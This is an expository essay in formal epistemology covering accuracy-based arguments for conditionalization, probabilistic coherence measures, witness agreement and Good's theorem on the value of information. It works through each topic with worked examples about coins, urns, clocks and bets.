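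The accuracy argument also does not show that outright beliefs must be consistent. In a lottery with 100 tickets and exactly one winner, someone might believe of each ticket that it will lose. One of these beliefs must be false, but the other 99 will be true. If a false belief is twice as bad as a true one is good, the set is worth 99 − 2 = 97, more than the 0 from having no beliefs about the tickets. The credences behind these beliefs, 0.99 that each ticket will lose, are coherent.

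### From coherence to conditionalization

A similar argument supports conditionalization, the rule for changing credences after an observation. Hilary Greaves and David Wallace showed that, on any strictly proper measure, a person who is about to learn something expects to be most accurate by planning to conditionalize.

The coin from the earlier example illustrates this. The person has a credence of 0.1 that it has two heads, and plans to change this to x if the first toss lands heads and to y if it lands tails. The expected Brier penalty on this one claim is

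0.45x² + 0.10(1 − x)² + 0.45y².

The expected penalty is lowest, at 0.082, when x is about 0.18 and y is 0, which are the credences that conditionalization requires. It would be 0.090 if the person planned to ignore the toss, and 0.138 if they planned to jump to 0.5 after a head. Ray Briggs and Pettigrew add a dominance argument. If a person's plan does not fit their prior, some other prior and plan would together be more accurate however things turn out.

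These arguments are about plans, and a person who has seen the coin land heads may wonder why they should stick to the plan. Judged by their old credences, keeping those credences still maximizes expected accuracy on a strictly proper measure, unless the person now disregards the possibility of tails. Hannes Leitgeb and Pettigrew exclude that possibility by counting accuracy only in situations where the evidence is true. Gallow objects that this presupposes a rule about responding to evidence which the pursuit of accuracy cannot justify. Gallow proposes instead that learning changes what it is rational to value, so the person stops caring about accuracy in situations the evidence rules out. This proposal makes the derivation work, but a critic might say that it restates the rule about evidence as a rule about values.

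### Measuring mutual support

BonJour described mutual support with a list of criteria. Beliefs cohere better if they are consistent, have many inferences connecting them, do not split into unrelated groups and leave few anomalies unexplained. The list does not specify how to weigh these criteria against one another. In 1946, the American philosopher C. I. Lewis had defined coherence more simply, calling a set coherent if each member is more probable given all the others.

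Olsson's *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* (2002) gives a counterexample to Lewis's definition. In a certain town, all and only students like to party, all and only people in their eighties watch birds, and very few people are both students and in their eighties. The claims that a murder suspect is a student, likes to party, is in their eighties and watches birds satisfy Lewis's definition, because each follows from another. But the first two claims make the last two very improbable.

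More recent accounts measure coherence by degrees. Tomoji Shogenji's measure compares how often two claims are true together with how often they would be if they were independent:

Shogenji's measure = P(A and B) / [P(A) × P(B)].

A value of 1 means that the claims are independent, and higher values mean that they support each other. Olsson and David Glass separately proposed a measure of overlap, which is the probability that both claims are true divided by the probability that at least one is:

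Olsson–Glass measure = P(A and B) / P(A or B).

Suppose two claims each have a probability of 0.3, and the probability that both are true is 0.25. Shogenji's measure is 0.25/(0.3 × 0.3), or about 2.78. The probability that at least one claim is true is 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.25 = 0.35, so the Olsson–Glass measure is 0.25/0.35, or about 0.71.

Shogenji's measure has a close connection with surprise. Before learning anything, the surprisal of A is −log₂ 0.3, or about 1.74 bits. Once a person learns B, the probability of A rises to 0.25/0.3, or about 0.83, and its surprisal falls to 0.26 bits. Learning B has removed about 1.47 bits, which is the logarithm of 2.78. For any pair of claims,

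log₂ [P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B))] = surprisal of A − surprisal of A given B.

The formula is symmetrical, so learning A reduces the surprise of B by the same amount as learning B reduces the surprise of A. When two claims conflict, the result is negative, and learning one makes the other more surprising. On this measure, two beliefs support each other if learning one would make the other less surprising. The measure doesn't show whether either belief is true.

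The Olsson–Glass measure is 1, its maximum, whether two witnesses both say that Steve committed a robbery or both say that the robber was Steve, Martin or David. Shogenji's measure is higher when both name only Steve. Olsson suggests that the Olsson–Glass measure captures how far the witnesses agree, while Shogenji's captures how striking their agreement is.

In *Why Coherence Matters*, Hartmann and Trpin (2023) argue that overlap alone can be a misleading measure of coherence. In one of their examples, a man is very likely to attend a party (0.9), and a woman who tends to avoid him will come with probability 0.6 if he does and 0.9 if he does not. In a second version, he is unlikely to come (0.1), but she likes his company and will come with probability 0.5 if he does and 0.1 if he does not. "He came" and "she came" seem to fit together better in the second version, but they overlap more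 in the first. Hartmann and Trpin therefore divide the overlap by what it would be if the claims were independent.

| Pair of claims | Shogenji | Olsson–Glass | Hartmann–Trpin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability 0.3 each, 0.25 together | 2.78 | 0.71 | 4.05 |
| Probability 0.3 each, independent | 1 | 0.18 | 1 |
| Guests, if she avoids him | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Guests, if she likes his company | 3.57 | 0.26 | 4.25 |

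The Olsson–Glass measure also never rises when someone adds a claim to a set. That is hard to accept, because "Tweety is a bird" and "Tweety cannot fly" fit together badly until someone adds "Tweety is a penguin", which explains how both can be true.

### Novels and witnesses

A standard objection to the idea that mutually supporting beliefs tend to be true is that fiction can also be highly coherent. Olsson remarks that a well-composed novel may be far more coherent than reality. For any coherent system of beliefs, it also seems possible to construct an equally coherent one that contradicts it, and at most one of the two can be entirely true.

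Lewis argued that coherence matters when the beliefs or reports come from independent sources. A novelist makes the parts of a story fit, so the fit is no evidence that the story is true. But when witnesses who have not spoken to one another tell the same story, their agreement would be an unlikely coincidence if the story were false.

Roche's *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* considers a crime with ten suspects, each with a 0.1 probability of being guilty. Suppose that each witness names the culprit with probability 0.3 and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. If one witness names Smith, the probability that Smith is guilty rises to 0.30. It reaches 0.62 if a second witness independently names Smith, and 0.86 if a third does. Each witness is wrong more often than not, but their agreement is good evidence. If the second and third had copied the first, the probability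 would have stayed at 0.30.

BonJour thought the witnesses did not need to be individually credible, provided they were independent. Lewis disagreed, and in this example Lewis was right. If every witness picks a suspect at random, they are as likely to agree on Smith whether or not Smith is guilty, so the probability that Smith is guilty stays at 0.1 however many agree. Michael Huemer and Olsson proved this more generally, although Huemer later came to doubt that their formal definition captures what we mean by independence.

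In defence of BonJour, Roche suggests that a witness lacks credibility if the witness's claim has a probability of 0.5 given the report. But if Smith is one of ten equally likely suspects, a report that raises the probability of his guilt from 0.1 to 0.5 is useful evidence.

If coherence can strengthen evidence but not create it, then pure coherentism, which holds that beliefs need support only from one another, faces a problem. One person's beliefs are also often not independent, because people tend to adopt beliefs that fit what they already think. Beliefs formed this way can fit together without being true, like the chapters of a novel. BonJour relied on beliefs that simply occur to people, such as those that come from looking around. These are more likely to be independent, but then observation, rather than coherence, connects them with the truth.

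### The impossibility results

A more coherent set of reports is not always more likely to be true, even when the sources are independent and partly reliable. Peter Klein and Ted Warfield gave an early argument for this, which was that adding a claim to a set can never raise the probability that all the claims in it are true. Adding "Tweety is a penguin" makes the set more coherent but also adds another claim that could be false. Luc Bovens and Olsson replied that the relevant probabilities are those that take the reports into account. A third witness's report can make the first two more credible, so a larger set of reported claims may be more probable than a smaller one.

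The impossibility results avoid this problem because they concern probabilities after the reports have come in. Bovens and Hartmann assume that the witnesses are independent and equally reliable, and compare sets of the same size whose claims had the same probability of all being true beforehand. The probability that all the claims are true, given the reports, is then

a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₙxⁿ).

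Here aᵢ is the prior probability that exactly i of the claims are false, and x is the probability that a witness reports a claim if it is false, divided by the probability that they report it if it is true. Better witnesses have a lower x.

The table applies this formula to two invented sets of three claims. In the first set, the claims are usually all false. In the second, usually exactly one is true. Within each set, the claims are equally probable.

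| | Usually all false | Usually one true |
|---|---|---|
| Prior: all three true | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Prior: exactly two true | 0.15 | 0 |
| Prior: exactly one true | 0 | 0.90 |
| Prior: none true | 0.75 | 0 |
| Shogenji's measure | 12.5 | 1.6 |
| Olsson–Glass measure | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| All true, given good witnesses (x = 0.1) | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| All true, given poor witnesses (x = 0.5) | 0.37 | 0.31 |

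Both measures rate the first set as much more coherent. The first set is also more likely to be true if the witnesses are poor, but less likely if they are good. Good witnesses rarely make two mistakes, so the main danger is that a single mistake produced the reports. This can happen with the first set, when exactly two claims are true, but not with the second.

No measure of coherence that depends only on the probabilities of the claims can solve this problem. Whichever of the two sets it rates as more coherent, the other is more likely to be true at some level of reliability. The example needs at least three claims, because with two claims and equal priors, the order never changes with reliability.

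Olsson's theorem uses only two witnesses who make the same claim. The initial probability that they are reliable is fixed, but the prior probability of the claim can vary, and the reports can change how reliable the witnesses seem. Under these assumptions, any measure whose value for the two reports depends on the probability of the claim will sometimes rate a less probable case as more coherent. The Olsson–Glass measure avoids this result because it always gives identical reports a value of 1, but it fails in the example above.

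### What survives

Bovens and Hartmann respond by giving up the idea that any two sets can be ranked. They compare how much the reports raise the probability of the claims with how much fully agreeing reports would have raised it. One set is more coherent than another only if it does better on this comparison at every level of reliability. This gives sensible results in clear cases. For example, two witnesses who place a corpse in the same house in Tokyo are more coherent than two who point to large areas that partly overlap. In other cases, neither set counts as more coherent.

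Another response is that the theorems rule out only an exceptionless connection between coherence and probability. Staffan Angere used computer simulations to show that, on almost all the established measures, the more coherent set is usually also the more probable one. Coherence can therefore be a useful rule of thumb for judging probability, even if it sometimes fails.

Hartmann and Trpin tested whether coherence can distinguish true sets of claims from false ones. They generated random sets of two to seven claims and counted a set as true only if every claim in it was true. All four of the measures they tested, including the Olsson–Glass measure, did better than chance. For larger sets, their own measure and a much more laborious one did best.

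The simulations require a true piece of evidence supporting each claim. Hartmann and Trpin add this condition because fairy tales can be coherent without any connection to reality. Their result therefore supports Lewis's view that coherence helps once there is some independent link to the truth. It does not show how well coherence works for people's actual beliefs, which may not resemble randomly generated ones.

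It is also unclear whether coherence contributes anything of its own. In *Why does coherence appear truth-conducive?*, Shogenji describes a simple model in which the prior probability of a hypothesis and its relation to each separate piece of evidence completely determine how probable it becomes. Similarly, in the Smith example, anyone who knew the prior and the quality of each witness could calculate the 0.62 without measuring coherence.

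Coherence is more useful when people do not know how good their sources are. Olsson and Stefan Schubert found that, in a typical case of witness agreement, greater coherence on some measures makes the witnesses more likely to be reliable. Schubert later proved, however, that no measure has this property in general. When someone's beliefs make one another improbable, that incoherence is often a good reason to check them, even before it is clear which one is wrong.

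## Why a coherent agent should want information and not surprise as such

Suppose two people are about to inspect both sides of a coin that has two heads. One has a credence of 0.9 that it has two heads, and the other has a credence of 0.001. The result has a surprisal of about 0.15 bits for the first person and about 10 bits for the second, and both end up certain of the truth. If surprise were good for its own sake, the second person would have done better only because their earlier belief was further from the truth.

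An agent that wanted surprise for its own sake would therefore do best to keep false expectations. It would also have to avoid learning from its surprises, since someone who knows that the coin has two heads gets no surprisal from tossing it. Measuring surprise by how far beliefs move does not solve this problem. When an observation makes someone certain of a hypothesis, its Bayesian surprise is minus the logarithm of their earlier credence in that hypothesis, so the two people again get 0.15 and 10 bits.

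Counting surprise as good only when it leads to a true belief still favours the person who began further from the truth, since both people reached the same true belief. Someone who values surprise could instead treat it as one good among several, always outweighed by the badness of a false belief. This is consistent, but then the value of surprise hardly ever affects what anyone should believe or do. It seems simpler to say that the learning was good and the surprise came with it, and that the value of correcting a false belief is no reason to be glad of having held it.

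### Surprisal as a penalty

On the logarithmic score, the penalty is the surprisal of the truth:

logarithmic penalty = −log₂ (credence in the possibility that is true).

Under the logarithmic score, the person in the earlier example, who has a credence of 0.9 that the coin is fair and 0.1 that it has two heads, gets a penalty of 0.15 bits if it is fair and 3.32 bits if it has two heads. Unlike the Brier score, the logarithmic score has no maximum penalty, and a credence of 0 in the truth gets an infinite penalty.

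Surprisal is a strictly proper score, so people expect the lowest penalty from their own credences. A person whose credence in heads is 0.55 expects a surprisal of 0.993 bits from the next toss. If they planned to switch to a credence of 0.9 without new evidence, they would expect 0.55 × 0.15 + 0.45 × 3.32, or about 1.58 bits, because they would still judge the chance of heads to be 0.55. An agent that wanted more surprise could always expect to get it by adopting credences that its evidence does not support.

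It may seem that an agent that counts surprise as a loss should avoid looking at anything. But the penalty for an opinion about the coin depends only on the opinion and the coin. If the coin has two heads, a person with a credence of 0.1 in that possibility has a penalty of 3.32 bits even if nobody ever tosses it. Refusing to look leaves the penalty where it is, while looking may reduce it. (An agent that is penalised only for failing to predict its own observations is in a different position, because it could do well by observing only predictable things.)

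### What to expect from a toss

Before tossing the coin, the person cannot expect the toss to make them more confident that it has two heads. Heads would raise their credence to about 0.18 and tails would lower it to 0, but the average, 0.55 × 0.18 + 0.45 × 0, is still 0.1. The same holds for any hypothesis H and any observation E that may or may not occur:

P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E) = P(H).

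This result is often called the conservation of expected evidence. If heads would be evidence for a hypothesis, tails must be evidence against it. A person who expects to become more confident whatever happens should already be more confident, or they are planning to respond to the evidence badly.

The person can still expect to get closer to the truth. Their expected credence in whichever hypothesis is true is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 before the toss, and about 0.84 after it. If the coin has two heads, the toss will raise their credence that it does, and if it is fair, the toss will on average raise their credence that it is. They cannot predict the direction of the change because they do not know which coin they have. In a LessWrong discussion of *the principle of predicted improvement*, one commenter describes this as a drift toward the truth.

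The entropy of an observation is the surprisal a person expects from it. Heads has a surprisal of 0.86 bits and tails 1.15, so the entropy of the toss is 0.55 × 0.86 + 0.45 × 1.15, or about 0.993 bits. Most of this entropy is not information about which coin it is. The Bayesian surprise would be 0.044 bits for heads and 0.152 for tails, so the expected information gain is 0.55 × 0.044 + 0.45 × 0.152, or about 0.093 bits.

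There is a simpler way to get the same number. Since Bayesian surprise is surprisal minus what would have remained for someone who knew which coin it was, averaging over heads and tails gives

expected information gain = entropy of the toss − average entropy for someone who knew the coin.

Someone who knew that the coin was fair would expect 1 bit of surprisal, and someone who knew that it had two heads would expect none. The average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 bits, which is 0.093 bits less than 0.993.

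Information theorists call this quantity the mutual information between the toss and the coin. It equals the expected fall in the entropy of the person's credences about the coin, from 0.469 bits before the toss to an average of 0.376 after it. A particular toss can still leave the person less sure. A head raises their credence that the coin has two heads from 0.1 to 0.18, which is closer to an even split, so the entropy rises to 0.684 bits.

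Expected information gain is never negative. Because the logarithmic score is strictly proper, someone who knew which coin it was would expect their own credences about the toss to produce no more surprisal than the person's. The gain is zero only if every hypothesis the person gives any credence assigns the same probabilities to the outcomes. The table below compares four coins.

| What the person believes about the coin | Expected surprisal of a toss | Expected information about the coin |
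|---|---|---|
| Fair (0.9) or two-headed (0.1) | 0.993 bits | 0.093 bits |
| Certainly fair | 1 bit | 0 |
| Two-headed (0.5) or two-tailed (0.5) | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Certainly two-headed | 0 | 0 |

An agent that chose tosses by their expected surprisal would slightly prefer the coin it knew was fair to the one it was unsure about, and could go on tossing it forever without learning anything about the coin. If it chose by expected information gain instead, it would toss the coin it was unsure about, and would lose interest as it became sure what kind of coin it was.

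### Good's theorem

So far this shows that a person can expect an observation to be informative, but not that the observation is worth having. In 1957, the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why we should prefer probabilities based on more evidence. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, recounts Ayer's example of a bet on a horse, Eclipse. Eclipse has one probability of winning given that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given many further facts. Ayer was criticizing the view that probability is a logical relation between a claim and some evidence. On that view both probabilities are correct, so it is unclear why anyone should base a bet on the second.

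The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a person who maximizes expected utility and updates by conditionalization never expects to do worse by making a free observation before a decision, and often expects to do better.

Suppose someone offers the person with the doubtful coin a bet that wins $6 if the coin has two heads and loses $1 if it is fair. The person can decide now or toss the coin first. Each entry in the table is the probability of a case multiplied by what the person would win or lose, which gives that case's contribution to the expected value of a choice.

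| | If the toss lands heads | If the toss lands tails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the bet | 0.10 × $6 − 0.45 × $1 = $0.15 | −0.45 × $1 = −$0.45 | −$0.30 |
| Decline | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Without tossing the coin, the person must choose a whole row, and the better row is declining, which is worth $0. If they toss it first, they can choose the better entry in each column, taking the bet after heads and declining after tails, which is worth $0.15.

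The general proof has the same structure. Let f(j, k) be the contribution that act j makes to expected utility in the cases where the person would observe k. Then

the sum over k of the highest f(j, k) ≥ the highest, over all j, of the sum of f(j, k) over k.

The left side is the expected utility of looking first, and the right side is that of choosing now. In each column, the best entry is at least as high as the entry for the act that is best without looking, so the sum of the best entries is at least as high as that act's total. The two sides are equal if the same act would be best whatever the person observed. For example, if the bet paid only $4, the person would decline it even after seeing heads, so seeing the toss would have no practical value.

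Others proved results of this kind before Good. The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published an argument for it in 1931. Ramsey's *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990), a note published sixty years after his death, contains another proof, and Leonard Savage included one in a 1954 book.

The theorem is about expected results, so looking can still leave the person worse off. If the coin is fair and lands heads, the person takes the bet and loses a dollar they would otherwise have kept.

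Good may also not have answered Ayer's question. Ayer had in mind what Rudolf Carnap called the principle of total evidence, which requires people to use all the evidence they already have, whereas Good's theorem is about gathering more. Good replied that we can think of our existing evidence as a record, and consulting the record as one more free observation. Bradley and Steele (2016) object in *Can free evidence be bad?* that this confuses two maxims, and that only the advice to seek new evidence follows from maximizing expected utility. Good's reply works well for a notebook whose contents a person has forgotten, but less well for facts they have in mind, because those should already be part of the credences they would use to decide whether to look.

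Looking has practical value because it lets a choice depend on the facts. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, defend the principle that a rational agent will make their act depend on the true answer to a question whenever they can do so freely. Suppose a bookmaker agreed to toss the coin in private and cancel the bet if it landed tails. The bet would be worth $0.15 to the person even though they didn't see the toss. They would make the same money as if they had looked, but learn nothing about the coin until the bookmaker paid out. Good's theorem therefore doesn't show that information has epistemic value apart from its use in decisions.

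### The accuracy version

Graham Oddie proved a version of the theorem in 1997 that replaces money with epistemic value. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, states it for any strictly proper measure of accuracy. If a person will learn which of several exclusive possibilities is true, and will conditionalize on it, they never expect learning it to make them less accurate. They expect it to make them more accurate if there is any chance that it will change their credences.

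The proof averages over what the person might observe. After any particular observation, they will expect their new credences to be more accurate than their old ones on a strictly proper measure, unless the two are the same. Their prior is an average of the possible posteriors, weighted by how likely they are to end up with each. Averaging these comparisons with the same weights therefore shows that, before observing anything, the person also expects the new credences to be at least as accurate as the old ones. Myrvold (2010), in *Epistemic Values and the Value of Learning*, reaches a similar conclusion from the requirement that epistemic values be stable.

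Under a strictly proper measure, people also expect their present credences to be more accurate than any others. Pettigrew explains that this is consistent with expecting to gain accuracy by looking, because a plan to look is not a set of credences. It leads to different credences depending on what is true, whereas switching to any particular credences now would not. The person with the doubtful coin expects to lose accuracy if they raise their credence in two heads to 0.18 without looking, but to gain accuracy if they raise it only after a head and lower it to 0 after a tail.

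As the earlier calculation showed, the toss lowers the expected Brier penalty on "two heads" from 0.090 to 0.082. But the penalty depends on which coin it is and how it lands:

| What happens | Penalty before the toss | Penalty after the toss |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coin lands heads | 0.010 | 0.033 |
| Fair coin lands tails | 0.010 | 0 |
| Two-headed coin lands heads | 0.810 | 0.669 |

If the coin is fair, one toss raises the average penalty from 0.010 to about 0.017. Someone who knew that the coin was fair, and who cared only about the person's Brier score on this claim, would advise against a single toss. The whole expected gain comes from the possibility that the coin has two heads. The theorem therefore shows that looking is justified from the person's own point of view, but a better-informed observer might disagree.

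Under the logarithmic score, however, the person's average penalty falls slightly if the coin is fair, from 0.152 bits to 0.145. This is because the score gives more weight to the difference between near certainty and complete certainty of the truth, and the person becomes completely certain if the coin lands tails. The person should expect to benefit from the toss under any strictly proper measure, but how much they benefit, and in which circumstances, depends on the measure.

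### Costs and hidden costs

*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the theorem's conclusion clearly false as usually stated, and looks for the problem in the proof's assumptions. The simplest assumption to drop is that looking is free. In the bet example, the toss is worth 15 cents, so the person should pay 10 cents for it but not 20. They should also consider what else they could do with the time. As Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019) remark, gathering and processing evidence almost always takes at least time and energy.

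Some downsides of information are less obvious. Bradley and Steele mention a friend who offers to tell someone the details of a surprise party. Learning them seems to have no downside, but it spoils something the person values, so the theorem does not apply.

If an experiment's only benefit is greater accuracy, it is hard to compare that benefit with the experiment's cost in money. Pettigrew solves this by setting an exchange rate between the two, such as how much money a given improvement in the Brier score is worth. The theory doesn't determine the rate, so people who agree on all the probabilities can reasonably disagree about whether an experiment is worth its cost.

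### People who avoid risk

Good also assumed that people maximize expected utility, but many do not. In an example by the economist Maurice Allais, a person holds one of 100 lottery tickets and faces two separate choices.

| | Tickets 1–89 | Ticket 90 | Tickets 91–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice: safe option | £1m | £1m | £1m |
| First choice: risky option | £1m | £0 | £5m |
| Second choice: safer option | £0 | £1m | £1m |
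| Second choice: riskier option | £0 | £0 | £5m |

Many people prefer the safe option in the first choice, because it guarantees £1 million, and the riskier option in the second, where neither option guarantees anything. Suppose they can find out, before choosing, whether their ticket is one of the first 89. If it is, their choice makes no difference. If it is not, they face the same choice in both cases, between £1 million for certain and a 10 in 11 chance of £5 million.

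If they would then take the gamble, looking before the first choice is the same as choosing the risky option, which they now reject. If they would take the certain million, looking before the second choice is the same as choosing the safer option, which they also reject. So they should prefer not to look before at least one of the two choices, and might even pay to avoid it.

Lara Buchak has defended a theory of rational choice that permits such preferences. In *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010), she argues that looking for more evidence is not always practically rational, because the possible gains may not make up for the risk that the evidence will mislead. Campbell-Moore and Salow argue that if Buchak's kind of risk-avoidance is rational, avoiding evidence can be epistemically commendable as well as practically rational.

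Pursuing accuracy might involve risk. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.5 in a claim and can consult a source that is right 60% of the time. Without the source, their Brier penalty is certain to be 0.25. If they consult it, their credence in whatever it reports will be 0.6, so their penalty will be 0.16 if the source is right and 0.36 if it is wrong. The expected penalty is slightly lower, at 0.24, but someone who cared mostly about avoiding a bad result could prefer the certain 0.25.

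The usual objection to such preferences is that others can exploit them. For example, the person would pay a bookmaker a dollar to withhold information. Ahmed and Salow list several replies, including that people seldom meet such bookmakers and could avoid them. They also point out that expected utility theory has odd results of its own. If someone values each extra dollar a little less than the one before, and always declines an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100, the theory requires them to decline an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum, however large. The dispute is not settled, but this seems a weak reason to distrust the accuracy version. Someone who accepts a guaranteed penalty of 0.25 to avoid a possible 0.36 turns down evidence they expect to help, and it is unclear what epistemic purpose that serves.

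### Imprecise credences

Some philosophers think that when evidence is vague, a person should have a range of credences instead of a single one. Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld, among others, showed that people with such credences may pay to avoid free evidence. Bradley and Steele give an example with two urns that each contain ten marbles. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but the person has no idea how they are divided between the urns. Someone tosses a fair coin to select an urn and then draws a marble from it.

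However the marbles are divided, the probability of drawing a black one is exactly 0.5. A bet that wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white has an expected value of 1. But once the person learns which urn the marble comes from, their credence in black becomes the whole range from 0 to 1, because that urn might contain no black marbles or only black ones. The bet's expected value then ranges from −1 to 3.

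Suppose the person always chooses the option whose lowest expected value is highest. If they learn which urn it was, they will decline the bet and end up with 0. Otherwise they will take it. They should therefore be willing to pay any amount less than 1 to avoid being told.

Bradley and Steele think that paying to avoid free evidence is irrational, and prefer a more permissive rule for choosing with imprecise credences, which sometimes allows people to pay but never requires it. This reduces the problem but doesn't restore Good's theorem. It is still strange that learning which urn it was could harm anyone. The person has no reason to think that one urn contains more black marbles than the other, so they could ignore the information and take the bet. This suggests that the problem is the rule for choosing, or allowing the credence to spread so widely, rather than the evidence.

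### Not knowing what the evidence is

Good's proof assumes that an observation reveals exactly one of several mutually exclusive possibilities. A coin toss does this, since the coin cannot land both heads and tails, but looking at something indistinct may not.

Ahmed and Salow borrow an example from the philosopher Timothy Williamson. A clock has no markings and a single hand that can point in any of 60 directions. A person who glances at it can rule out every position except the true one and its two neighbours. If the hand points at 53, their evidence is that it points at 52, 53 or 54. If it points at 52, their evidence is that it points at 51, 52 or 53, so the two sets of possibilities overlap. The person cannot tell exactly what their evidence is, because otherwise they could work out that the hand points at the middle position.

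Suppose they can buy a ticket for 60 cents that pays $1 if the hand points at an odd number, and another that pays $1 if it points at an even number. Before looking, they should buy neither. If the hand points at 53, two of the three remaining positions are even, so their credence in "even" rises to 0.67 and they buy the "even" ticket, which pays nothing. If it points at an even number, they make the opposite mistake. They know in advance that looking will cost them 60 cents.

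The average of their possible credences in "odd" is still 0.5, so their expected posterior equals their prior. But their credence will move away from the truth wherever the hand points. Conservation of expected evidence is therefore not enough to make evidence worth having.

One could object that after a glance, the person would put most of their credence in the central position. If they had a credence of 0.8 in the true position and 0.1 in each neighbour, looking would help them. Ahmed and Salow accept this, but show that as long as each neighbour gets a credence above 0.25, there is a ticket price at which looking no longer helps. They also argue that nobody thought Good's theorem depended on such details of eyesight.

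The conservation of expected evidence also fails in other cases. Pettigrew imagines a handkerchief that is rose, teal or ochre, with a credence of 1/3 in each. Its owner will say "rose or teal" if it is rose or teal, and "teal or ochre" if it is ochre. Someone who conditionalizes only on the content of the answer will have a credence of 1/2 in teal whichever answer they hear. Bernhard Salow and Nilanjan Das call an inquiry biased if a person knows beforehand that it will make them more confident of some claim.

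To fix this, the person should conditionalize on the fact that the owner gave a particular answer, as well as on what the answer was. The owner says "teal or ochre" only when the handkerchief is ochre, so hearing it should lower the credence in teal to 0. The expected credence in teal is then 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/3, as it should be. Miriam Schoenfield proved that people who update in this way can expect to benefit from any free evidence.

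Philosophers dispute whether anyone could follow this rule with the clock, since they would have to know exactly what their evidence was. Salow concludes that people cannot be in such a situation, and that we must have misdescribed what a glance at the clock reveals. Pettigrew thinks they can be, and that someone who wants to know whether the number is odd should not look. Pettigrew's answer is more plausible as advice, because a person has no reason to consult a source about a question if they know it will mislead them and they cannot correct for this.

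Whether the agent should look at the clock depends on which question matters to them. Looking raises their Brier penalty on whether the number is odd from 0.25 to 0.44, but it lowers their total penalty for their credences in the 60 positions from 0.98 to 0.67.

### Which questions matter

Expected information gain also depends on the question being asked. Tossing a coin known to be fair gives no information about its bias, but it gives 1 bit about how the coin landed. If someone tosses it a thousand times and writes down the results, reading the list gives 1,000 bits about what it contains. An agent that counted every question equally would do better to read the list than to toss a coin that might be biased. Calling the results noise assumes that nobody cares about them for their own sake.

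One solution is to give questions different weights. Pettigrew compares learning the number of blades of grass on a neighbour's lawn with learning something about the fundamental nature of reality. A small improvement in credences about the nature of reality may be worth more than a large improvement in credences about the grass. A weighted Brier score can represent this by multiplying each claim's penalty by its importance. It remains strictly proper, so the accuracy version of Good's theorem still holds.

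Weights can represent how much something matters without explaining why. One reason information can matter is that a decision depends on it. Information about the doubtful coin is worth 15 cents to someone considering the $6 bet and nothing to someone considering the $4 one. But decisions don't explain the importance of questions that people want to answer for their own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows a true belief about the correct theory of physics to be worth ten times as much as one about the grass in Hyde Park, but this weighting reflects someone's priorities without justifying them.

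Another limitation is that people calculate expected information from their own credences. Someone who is certain that a coin is fair expects to learn nothing about its bias from a toss, even if the coin has two heads. Their credences can be coherent, and Good's theorem gives them no reason to toss it. A person with even a small doubt has some reason to toss the coin, so the theorem is most useful to people who have not ruled out the truth.

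## Whether surprising evidence supports a theory more strongly

Even if surprise has no value of its own, surprising observations may be better evidence than expected ones. Einstein's special theory of relativity entails that clocks moving at close to the speed of light run measurably slow, and that slowly moving clocks seem to keep the same time as stationary ones. Physicists have verified both predictions, but only the first seems impressive. Horwich uses this example in *Probability and Evidence* to illustrate the common view that theories gain a lot of support from surprising predictions and little from expected ones.

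### Dividing by the probability of the observation

Bayes' rule explains much of this view's appeal. Dividing both sides of the rule by the prior gives

P(H | E) / P(H) = P(E | H) / P(E).

If the theory entails the observation, P(E | H) is 1, so P(H | E)/P(H) equals 1/P(E). As Ballivian (2014) points out in *Probability and Surprising Events*, the less probable the observation was beforehand, the more it confirms the theory. The increase in the theory's log probability, measured in bits, equals the surprisal of the observation.

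Suppose a physicist began with a credence of 0.01 in relativity, 0.99 in its prediction that slow-moving clocks keep normal time, and 0.02 in its prediction that fast-moving clocks run slow. Verifying the first prediction would raise the credence in relativity to 0.0101, or by about 0.01 bits, while verifying the second would raise it to 0.5, or by 5.6 bits.

Many theories make an observation probable without entailing it. The boost is then the number of bits by which the theory lowers the observation's surprisal, which is the logarithm of Shogenji's measure of mutual support. On that measure, the observations that support a theory most are the ones that cohere with it best, so valuing surprising evidence is partly the same as valuing coherence.

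To compare two theories, we can divide one posterior by the other, and P(E) drops out:

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)].

The last term, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more probable the observation is under one theory than under the other. The table shows how observations change the probability of a theory with a prior of 0.1 whose only rival has a prior of 0.9.

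| Probability of the observation if the theory is true | If the rival is true | Surprisal | Credence in the theory afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 3.2 bits | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 bits | 0.11 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 10.0 bits | 0.10 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 6.8 bits | 0.01 |

The most surprising of these observations supports neither theory, because neither predicts it better than the other. The next most surprising one counts heavily against the theory. Surprising predictions tend to be good evidence only because rival theories usually make them improbable.

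A theory can lose support when it predicts correctly, and gain support when it predicts wrongly, if a rival assigned a higher probability to the same prediction. In an example from Skillful Reasoning's *Surprising Implications of Bayesianism*, two hypotheses each start at 50%. The first gives an outcome a probability of 80%, and the second gives it 90%. If the outcome occurs, the first hypothesis falls to about 47%. If it does not occur, the first hypothesis rises to 67%.

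### Severe tests

The philosopher Karl Popper valued risky predictions for a different reason. He denied that evidence can make a general theory probable. No number of observations can prove such a theory, but a single one can refute it, so scientists should try to refute their theories and give credit only to those that survive severe tests. Popper admired the 1919 eclipse expeditions because they could have refuted Einstein's theory, and complained that psychoanalysts could explain any behaviour after the event.

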